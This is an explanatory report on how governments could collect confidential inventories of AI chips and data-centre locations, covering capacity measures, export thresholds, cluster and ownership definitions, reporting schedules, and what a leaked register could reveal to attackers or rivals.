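# Confidential Reporting of AI Computing Capacity and Hardware Locations to Regulators

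## What compute reporting is and why governments want it

Compute reporting means telling a government how much AI computing hardware a company has and where it is located. ("Compute" means computing power.) A typical report identifies the company that owns or operates the chips, their number or combined computing power, and the site. President Biden ordered such reports for the largest US installations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Malaysia is now preparing its own law. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants companies that plan data centres there to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they import.

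*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for governing AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, and whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Only a handful of companies make the advanced ones.

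### Chips, clusters and two kinds of number

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Researchers first used graphics processing units (GPUs) for this work, and officials still tend to call every AI chip a GPU. Training means passing very large amounts of data through a model while adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question.

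One chip cannot do enough arithmetic to train the largest models, so developers connect thousands of accelerators through a fast network to form a computing cluster. They house the cluster in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and connections. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Once trained, the same model can run on a few GPUs. Reporting proposals concentrate on large clusters mainly because it is hard to train a frontier model on a small one.

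Two numbers describe this activity, and people often confuse them. Computing capacity is a rate, the most operations per second that a set of chips could perform. Training compute is a total, all the operations that went into making one model. The two are related as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of running × share of the peak actually reached

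Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and each can perform 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the rating of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The capacity of the cluster is 10^20 operations per second. At full speed it would reach a total of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 percent of the peak it would need 29 days. (The 2023 US order used 10^20 and 10^26 as its thresholds for clusters and for models.)

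But the same cluster could also run a chatbot for those 29 days, or stand idle. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI computing goes to inference, and they cite Amazon's estimate of 90 percent for its own cloud business. A capacity report therefore gives an upper limit on what the owner could have trained. A regulator can use it to rule out larger training runs, but not to learn what the owner did train.

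### Counting hardware and watching its use

To find out what customers run on the chips, a regulator would have to monitor workloads, which requires different data and is much more intrusive. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud companies could learn about their customers. From billing records and basic technical data, a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference and measure how much computing each used. It could not determine what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper also distinguishes keeping records from reporting them. It proposes that in many cases providers keep the information and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but report proactively in cases such as a very large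 training run.

An inventory of chips and sites needs none of this. The customer's identity is a borderline case, because it reveals who uses the hardware but not what for. The US Commerce Department's export rule of November 2026 is an example. As the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers customers that train models on such a company's behalf, and a count of chips would not identify them.

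### Who holds which piece of the information

The information a regulator wants already exists, but it is spread across different companies in the supply chain. One company may fill several of the roles below. Google and Amazon, for example, own chips, run data centres and rent out computing power.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, the chip models and the quantities | Where the chips go after a resale |
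| Exporter or reseller | The buyer, the destination and the shipping papers | Whether the chips stay at the destination |
| Chip owner | The number, model and location of its chips | What renters run on them |
| Data-centre operator | The building, its power supply and its direct customers | Who uses the computing power in the end |
| Colocation landlord (supplies building and power to a tenant that owns the computers) | The tenant and the electricity it draws | The exact hardware and the tenant's own customers |
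| Cloud provider | Billing identities, hours of chip use and coarse technical data | The content of the work and who stands behind a customer |
| Tenant or cloud customer | The work itself | For a cloud customer, often the physical machine |

Malaysia shows how little of this information may reach a government. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. On 1 December 2026, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). His ministry also lacked details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found that understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose such things, confidentiality agreements bind most of them, and colocation operators may know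 little about the final users (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026).

Electricity consumption is a poor measure of how many AI chips a data center holds, although a government can get the figures without asking about chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, that neither necessarily draws its rated power in real work, and that other processors, memory, networking and cooling use shares of the power that vary by site. On the ratings alone, the same load could represent about 40 percent more H100s than B200s. Chips may also stay uninstalled, drawing no power, long after import. Consumption figures can give a government grounds for suspicion, but it still needs a count of the chips.

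### What governments would do with it

Governments want to find the few organisations able to train frontier models. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of an advanced model from its public announcement. A law requiring safety measures during training is hard to enforce if the regulator does not know that a training run exists. Public sources give a rough idea of who has a lot of hardware. Satellite images show large data centres, but most of those contain general-purpose computers. A list of large clusters would narrow the search much further and tell the regulator where to direct its questions. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), reporting large data centres does little for safety by itself and is combined with three other duties: notifying the government before a frontier training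 run, describing security measures, and sharing the results of safety tests.

Export controls restrict the hardware itself, so an inventory matters more for enforcing them. Without one, investigators have to establish the facts case by case. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspected of diverting chips. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the department sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities a month later. The joint statement of November 2026 that gave these dates announced no charges against the company, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. The situation in Malaysia is even less clear. Johari acknowledged that some companies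 had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Later that month, in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said that he had yet to see documents showing that tenants had traded the chips. With a standing inventory, an inspector could compare import papers with the hardware in the racks and at least establish whether anything was missing.

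Of the uses for compute reporting, protecting critical sites has the least evidence behind it. Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) cites a remark by Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, that no rule currently requires an operator to notify anyone if a flood damages a data centre. He was asking for incident reports rather than an inventory. Still, an authority would probably need a list of what is located where to decide which sites should get power back first, or get help against hackers.

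The most ambitious use of compute reporting is to check agreements that limit or pace AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can be confident no covert, dangerous development is under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. An inventory helps only with accounting for the chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants states to begin identifying chip stockpiles at home and abroad now. Most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Once hardware has spread widely, a government may be unable to trace it, though Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

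Sastry and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. Large unexplained investments in AI chips could have a similar effect on rivals. An inventory of chips would only partly relieve rivals' fears, because they would still have to guess how the chips were being used. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that openness could speed up a race in some cases.

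Interest in such tools now extends well beyond policy researchers. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". At launch it had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) soon reported more than 1,200. The signatories asked Washington to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads this as a call to prepare mechanisms for later coordination, not a demand to slow down now. The request is evidence that people inside the industry want the means to pace development, but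 it does not mention chip inventories, which are one of several candidates.

### Precision against exposure

All of these uses require detail. An export inspector can do a good deal with a count for each building that lists chip models and serial numbers, but nothing with a national total. The same list would be useful to a thief, saboteur, competitor or foreign intelligence service. Collecting the reports in one place increases the risk. An intruder who breaks into one landlord's files today learns only about that landlord, but a regulator that collects reports from everyone creates a record that no company in the table above has.

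Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that the information companies disclose to regulators could become "a prime target for espionage", and that even an official who moves from the regulator to a competing firm could take valuable information with them. Their strongest language concerns reports of training runs, which reveal more about a company's progress than a chip count does. But they apply the warning generally to reports under the 2023 order, which also covered clusters. Tan concluded that Malaysia's immediate priority should be a secure and confidential way to report, so that the authorities can identify the affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets.

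There is also a case for collecting much less data, or none, partly because reporting is a burden. When the US government proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that open-source projects often have no clear owner and would struggle to report on "ownership and possession". That objection concerns model weights rather than hardware. A company with 100,000 accelerators already knows it has them, and listing them costs little compared with buying them. The harder burden for hardware inventories is probably legal, because operators have promised their clients confidentiality and would need a law that overrides the promise.

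A more serious objection is that hardware is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that some models trained with a lot of compute pose minimal threats, while better-performing models trained with less could pose far greater ones, and it asked for thresholds based on performance. It still said the data would help the government understand the country's industrial capabilities and vulnerabilities, and it did not raise leaks as an objection.

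The link also weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, matching it in two years with a run of the same length on the same chips would take about 11,000 chips at the lower rate and about 28 at the higher one. Developers are also learning to spread training across separate sites, each of which might fall below a reporting threshold. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but then more firms have to report, and the register becomes longer and more valuable to steal. Most of this objection does not apply to export enforcement, because an official looking for a diverted chip does not need to know how dangerous a model it could train.

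The last difficulty is checking whether companies report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime can independently verify reported training compute by technical means, and it describes the accuracy of reporting under the 2023 US order as untested against anyone trying to cheat. Hardware inventories are easier to check because inspectors can visit buildings, but they can only visit the ones they know about. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. In the worst case, a government would have an exact record of the hardware held by law-abiding firms, which it might fail to keep secure, and still not know about the hardware it most wanted to find.

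## Measuring capacity and describing location

An official should be able to tell from a company's report which chips the company has, their combined computing power and which building to visit. The table below gives an invented entry for the first of a cloud company's two sites, which are 40 kilometres apart.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Chip model and count | Nvidia H100, SXM version: 62,000 |
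| Status | 60,000 installed, 2,000 in storage |
| Peak performance of installed chips | 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second (16-bit, dense) |
| Network | 400 Gbit/s between machines, 800 Gbit/s to the second site |
| Electrical power | 90 MW grid connection, 75 MW highest draw |
| Owner | A leasing company |
| Operator | The cloud company |
| Main user | An AI developer, with 70 percent of installed chips |
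| Site | Site number, street address, building |
| Date | Counted on 31 March, filed on 15 April |

Even an honest company can get most of these fields wrong, and two honest companies can fill them in differently.

### From a chip count to a capacity

To calculate its capacity, a company multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's peak speed and adds up the results:

capacity = sum over all models of (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

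The peak speed comes from the manufacturer. For the SXM version of the H100, which goes into large servers, it is about 989 trillion operations per second. The plug-in card version is about a quarter slower, so the model field needs to include the version as well as "H100".

The figure of 989 trillion depends on three conventions. First, it applies to 16-bit numbers, which have 16 binary digits each. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 works twice as fast but less precisely. Second, the figure is "dense", meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. This can at best double the speed, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure. Third, the industry counts the chip's basic step, multiplying two numbers and adding a third (a multiply-accumulate), as two operations.

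Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the law requires a report above 10^20 operations per second:

| How the company counts | Capacity (operations per second) | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense, multiply-accumulate as one operation | 4.9 × 10^19 | No |
| 16-bit, dense, multiply-accumulate as two | 9.9 × 10^19 | No, by about 1 percent |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 2.0 × 10^20 | Yes |
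| 8-bit, dense | 2.0 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^20 | Yes |

The US Commerce Department settled two of these choices in its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), which excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations. But the rule did not specify a bit length, referring only to "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold of 10^20 corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits, so a company with 75,000 could have argued that it was above or below the threshold. Neither reading is absurd, because developers do train models partly in 8-bit arithmetic.

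US export controls use a measure that mostly avoids this problem. Total processing performance (TPP) takes the bit length into account:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

An H100 at 16 bits has a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. Some chips don't speed up in exact proportion, and for those a rule still has to specify which format counts. For a group of chips, companies add up the individual values to get the "aggregate TPP", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Exporters already know how to classify these chips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 export rule left the technical parameters for controlled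 chips unchanged.

Neither measure includes memory. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed and have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory, so one chip can hold a larger model. A regulator that collected only a total could not tell a hall full of H100s from a hall full of H200s, and would also have no chip count to compare with import papers.

### What the thresholds cover

The November 2026 export rule sets its limit for customers from restricted countries at 12 million aggregate TPP. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, which fits a rounded value of 16,000 TPP per chip.

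At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the export threshold. The gap is large because the two numbers serve different purposes. The government used 10^20 to identify organisations that could train a frontier model quickly. At 40 percent of peak performance, a cluster of that size completes a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, while 758 H100s would take more than ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new control as aimed at computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

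The 10^20 threshold would have covered very few companies. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024. Yet a company could stay below the 10^20 threshold and still train a frontier model. A developer with 90,000 H100s would be below it at 16-bit precision and could reach 10^26 operations in under 33 days. With 50,000, it would take about 59 days. A register based on hardware alone would have missed these developers, but the 2024 proposal had a separate trigger for training runs above 10^26 operations, which would have required them to report their plans.

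The export threshold applies to the customer's share of a data centre's capacity, not to the total. An operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company is covered by the rule, while one with 100,000 H100s and no customers from the listed countries is not. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, and the rule adds Macau. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must combine the capacity of separate customers. Two unrelated Chinese firms with 500 H100s each would have access to 7.9 million TPP apiece, which is below the threshold, but their combined 15.8 million would exceed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers how capacity is added up a key issue for industry to raise in its comments.

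A third threshold, from electricity regulation, is based on power instead. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, has created a registration class for large computing sites. It covers sites with at least 20 megawatts of connected capacity at a single high-voltage grid connection and at least one megawatt of computer load, according to Nixon Peabody's *data center siting strategies* (2026). At 700 watts per chip, 101,000 H100s need about 71 megawatts before cooling, so a cluster at the 10^20 threshold would qualify if it had one grid connection. But 758 H100s need only about half a megawatt, so an operator could house them in an ordinary building that isn't on NERC's list. The list will also include many data centres with hardly any AI chips.

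NERC's definition is useful for the power field of a hardware report because it separates the capacity of the connection from the load of the computers. A company that writes only "90 MW" could mean either figure or its average consumption. If the company reports both, an official can roughly check the number of chips it claims to operate. A site with a 20-megawatt connection could power at most about 28,600 H100s at their rated power, even with no other equipment, so the official would have reason to question a claim of 60,000 chips in operation there.

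### When two sites are one cluster

Capacity also depends on which machines count as part of a cluster. The 2024 proposal counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 300 Gbit/s. Any chain of such connections was enough, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to one cluster even without a direct link between A and C. The definition did not require the machines to be in the same building.

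The invented company above has 60,000 installed chips at each of its two sites. Each site has a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the threshold, but together they have 1.2 × 10^20, which is above it. Their 800 Gbit/s link would probably make them one cluster, while a 200 Gbit/s link would leave two smaller ones that nobody had to report. The wording did not specify whether 300 Gbit/s meant each machine's connection or all the cables between two buildings combined, and a company could have argued that a line between two towns is not "data center networking".

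The 2026 export rule defines linked data centres by function. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that data centres are "linked" if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This definition makes it harder to avoid the rule by slightly slowing a cable, but it is less precise. Cloud companies routinely balance work between sites. If a Chinese customer rents 300 H100s in each of three linked data centres, its 900 chips come to 14.2 million TPP and exceed the threshold, although no single site comes close to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to apply and advises companies to document their method.

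A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by giving sites and clusters separate ID numbers. The company reports each chip once, under the site where it is located, and the cluster's entry lists its sites and the speed of the links between them. If the company instead filed a full count for each site and another for the cluster, anyone adding up the filings would count each chip twice. Separate entries also let the regulator recalculate the clusters itself if it later changes the definition.

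### Owner, operator and main user

Double counting is most likely in colocation. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the US data-centre rules of January 2025, since rescinded, took into account that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the computers, provide their cybersecurity and use them. The 2024 proposal applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. A leasing company that owns 60,000 chips and a cloud company that operates them could each reasonably claim to possess them. The national total would be 60,000 too high if both reported the chips, and 60,000 too low if each left the reporting to the other.

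One remedy is to make a single party responsible for reporting the chip count. The chip owner is the natural choice because it has the purchase records, but the operator knows better what is in the racks, and the owner may be abroad. Whichever the regulator chooses, the other parties can name the site and the responsible company without reporting the count again. The landlord's report is still a useful check, because if the landlord names a tenant that has filed nothing, the regulator can contact that tenant.

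Heim and colleagues analyse compute providers as legal entities rather than by physical location. That makes sense for identifying who could train a model, since one company may control chips at many sites. But an inspector visiting a building also needs to know whose chips are there, because several companies may share it. A report should therefore give the company's legal identity, including its parent company, and the site. Heim and colleagues also argue that AI companies should not escape the proposed rules by classifying their use as internal. In an inventory, a developer that runs its own chips should list itself as the main user.

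The meaning of "main user" is less obvious for rented chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), US officials regard a customer as the primary remote user if it has more than 50 percent of a data centre's total compute. Suppose customer A reserves 600 of 1,000 chips but runs them half the time, while customer B reserves 400 and runs them constantly. A has 60 percent of the reserved capacity, but B does 57 percent of the work. Reserved capacity is probably the better basis for a hardware report, because the operator can take it from the contract without monitoring what customers do.

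Correctly naming a data centre's main user may still leave out the customer that export officials care about most. A customer with 800 of a data centre's 100,000 H100s would not be listed as the main user, yet it could exceed the export rule's limit of 12 million TPP. To support that rule as well, an inventory needs a second entry for any restricted customer above the limit.

### Chips in transit and in storage

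In March 2025, Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, described a US request to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to ensure that servers reached the intended data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). An inventory that counts only installed chips leaves out those in transit. If 5,000 chips are in transit on 31 March, the seller may already have removed them from its books and the buyer may not have added them yet. The register then omits all 5,000, even though both companies reported correctly by their own rules. If the sales contract transfers ownership at departure but the seller waits for confirmation of delivery before removing the chips, both companies may list them.

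To prevent this, the regulator can require a status for every batch (in transit, stored, installed or retired) and make one named company responsible for it until the next company confirms receipt. The November 2026 export rule gave certain shipments already under way 30 days to arrive, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A journey that long can easily run past the end of a month or quarter.

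Stored chips need a separate total. The hypothetical company cannot train anything today with the 2,000 chips in its warehouse, so including them would overstate the capacity of its cluster. But stored chips are easier to move than installed ones, so an export inspector would want to see them first.

### How exact the location should be

"Location" can mean anything from a country to a shelf. The official's task determines how much detail is necessary.

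| Level | Task for which it is enough | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Applying national limits on chip exports | The data centre that received the chips |
| Grid region or connection point | Planning electricity supply | The owner and type of the hardware |
| Campus (neighbouring buildings under one operator) | Tracing a cluster, setting priorities in an emergency | The building that an inspector should enter |
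| Coordinates | Comparison with satellite images and flood maps | The tenant or floor in a shared building |
| Building, with the tenant's area | Inspection, comparison with import papers | The position of a particular chip |
| Rack | Finding one serial number in a spot check | A lasting record, since staff move machines |

Long-standing US export reports contain little detail, but enough to show which countries receive the goods. For each covered shipment, the exporter gives the item's control number and the number of units, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. PART 743* adds only the country of final destination. Country totals would also have been enough to check one of the 2025 rules that Mondaq describes, which required certain approved companies to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the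 United States and allied countries. Under the same set of rules, other companies could get approval to build at specified locations and up to a specified scale, and an official would have needed figures for each site to check that they stayed within those limits.

The precision of coordinates depends on the number of decimal places. Two decimal places of a degree fix a position to within about a kilometre, which is enough to find a campus. Four fix it to within about eleven metres. An emergency planner checking whether a data centre lies on a flood plain probably needs a precision between the two. Coordinates at any of these precisions don't show which tenant of a building owns the chips on a particular floor, so a street address and hall number will usually be more useful to an inspector.

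Regulators have little reason to collect rack positions in advance, because an inspector needs them on the day of the visit, when the operator can supply a current list. A list filed months earlier would contain errors because technicians had since replaced or moved machines, and the inspector could not easily tell those errors from missing chips. It makes more sense to require operators to keep the list and show it on request.

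### How often to report

A company can report either the chips it has on a certain day or the changes since its last report. The two are related as follows:

chips now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

Exporters are well placed to report changes. According to A&O Shearman, the 2026 rule lets them ship controlled chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in five higher-risk countries, including Malaysia, if they file monthly reports. But an exporter may not know when a chip later leaves the data centre. If nobody records the departure, every later total will be wrong until someone counts the hardware.

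Limits on shipments have a similar weakness. One exception in the 2025 rules allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer that used the full allowance for three years would have accumulated about 5,100 without exceeding the limit in any year.

Quarterly counts take less work than monthly ones, but a company could finish a large training run between filings. Suppose it brings a cluster of 101,000 H100s into operation on 16 April, one day after a filing date in the 2024 proposal. It could complete a 29-day training run by 15 May, two months before the next filing. The Commerce Department therefore wanted companies to report their plans for the following six months as well. This gives the government advance warning if the plans are honest and do not change, but it creates another way to count chips twice. A cluster planned for September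 would appear in the April filing and again in July, so planned chips need their own line and a project number.

Event reports are due when something specific happens, such as a sale of the chips or their removal from the site. They suit export enforcement because a diverted chip can leave the country long before the next quarterly count. They can also record changes that a hardware count would not show. For example, under the 2026 rule, an operator may need a new licence if it begins to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, even if every chip stays where it is. However, a regulator that receives no report cannot tell whether nothing happened or the company failed to file. The 2024 proposal would have required companies that had reported once to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that they had nothing new to report.

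A full inventory count every quarter, with event reports within a few days, would probably be enough, while exporters continued to report shipments monthly. The regulator would still have to define each event. For example, an operator could date a change involving a restricted customer from the contract signing, the first use of the chips, or the day the customer's share passes 12 million TPP, and these dates may be months apart.

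## What an attacker or competitor could learn from a report

A leaked report does harm if an attacker or competitor learns something new from it and can still act on that information. The address of a huge data center campus is often already public, and a plan to buy chips in March is of little use to a competitor by June. The table gives rough estimates for the main fields.

| Field | Who gains most | What is already public | How long it stays useful |
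|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a large campus | Saboteurs, hostile states | Usually the address itself | Years |
| Address of a small site | Thieves, saboteurs, hostile states | Often nothing | Years |
| Internal layout, links between sites | Saboteurs, hostile states | Outdoor equipment | Until the operator rebuilds, often years |
| Tenants and main users | Thieves of model weights, hostile states, rivals | Some large deals | The length of the contract |
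| Exact chip models and counts | Foreign intelligence, rivals, suppliers | Estimates for large sites | About a year |
| Chips in storage or transit | Thieves of chips | Almost nothing | Days or weeks |
| Planned purchases and start dates | Rivals, suppliers, investors | Visible construction, company announcements | Months |

### What outsiders can already find out

The research institute Epoch AI publishes data on large AI data centres. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The ranking also projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

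Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts get these figures. They usually start with a news story or a permit and then look for the building in satellite images. AI data centres stand out because they have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. In one case the analysts knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then estimate the number of chips from the power and the company's recent chip purchases. They also use air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the permit applications sometimes include blueprints.

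Epoch AI's power estimates are rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For chips other than Nvidia's, the institute assumes that the computing equipment as a whole needs 1.74 times the chips' own power. An estimate of 100 megawatts therefore implies about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, but the factor of 1.4 gives a range of 41,000 to 80,000, even if the analysts have guessed the chip model correctly. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for the Fairwater site, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken its condensers for cooling towers.

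Small sites are the larger gap in public information. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent, and says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A customer can exceed the 2026 export threshold at a site far smaller than 100 megawatts, so public sources are weakest on many of the sites an export inspector would want to see.

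Outside the United States, even the operator's name is often missing. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected news articles, government announcements and industry reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. They found no operator for 53 percent of the projects, but these made up only 36 percent of the investment, so the operators of expensive projects were easier to identify. Chip counts were not public for most projects, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. This is imprecise because building costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. They also warn that some governments deliberately underreport, which leaves gaps, especially in China. An operator missing from their data isn't necessarily secret, since a local competitor may know who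 it is.

A confidential report would replace these estimates with exact counts for each chip model. It would also add facts that satellite images cannot show, such as chips in storage, the layout inside the building and dates for future purchases. Tenants are sometimes already public. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, but its analysts say that the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret.

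### Saboteurs and hostile states

The best-documented physical attacks on data centres took place in the Gulf in March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) cite Amazon's confirmation that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and that it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time.

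Nothing in these accounts indicates that Iran used a confidential document. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, but Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are massive and hard to hide. The fences and guards that keep out intruders do not protect them from missiles.

Iran also seems to have found a site whose location was not public. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a computing cluster under construction for OpenAI and its partners. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites two people familiar with the matter who confirmed the location, near an air base that hosts US troops. It is unclear how Iran found it. The case suggests that keeping a large site out of a government register would not hide it from a capable state for long.

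But a register could become more valuable to attackers as companies and governments react to the strikes. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the rest of the campus over several places and possibly put some of it underground or inside mountains, although G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. Such sites would be harder to identify from space. A leaked address would also remain useful to attackers because the operator can't move the building.

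For a large campus, the links between sites may be more useful to an attacker than the address. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and the backup system was not designed to handle that loss. An attacker who knew which buildings could replace one another would know which ones to hit together. The network field in a hardware report gives some of this information by showing which sites work as one cluster. A floor plan would help an attacker choose a target within the site, such as the room where the cables between clusters meet.

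Tenant names can also make a building a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon runs US military work there. Amazon declined to comment, and an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities. The claim may be propaganda, but it suggests that a tenant entry could put a building at risk even if the entry is wrong or the tenant has moved out.

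The threat remains. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened to attack US-linked data centres in the region if Washington ordered new strikes.

Individuals have fewer ways to find a target than a state does, and they may look for a person instead of a building. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had argued for a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). The councillor was unhurt, and police called the incident isolated. A hardware report needs to include a contact at the company, but a job title and an office address are enough.

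### Thieves of chips and model weights

A chip thief would look first at what is in storage. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 export rules, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the price of a data-centre GPU at about $30,000, so the 2,000 spare H100s in the invented company's entry would be worth about $60 million. These chips are packed in crates and are much easier to steal than chips in a running cluster, where staff would notice the loss at once.

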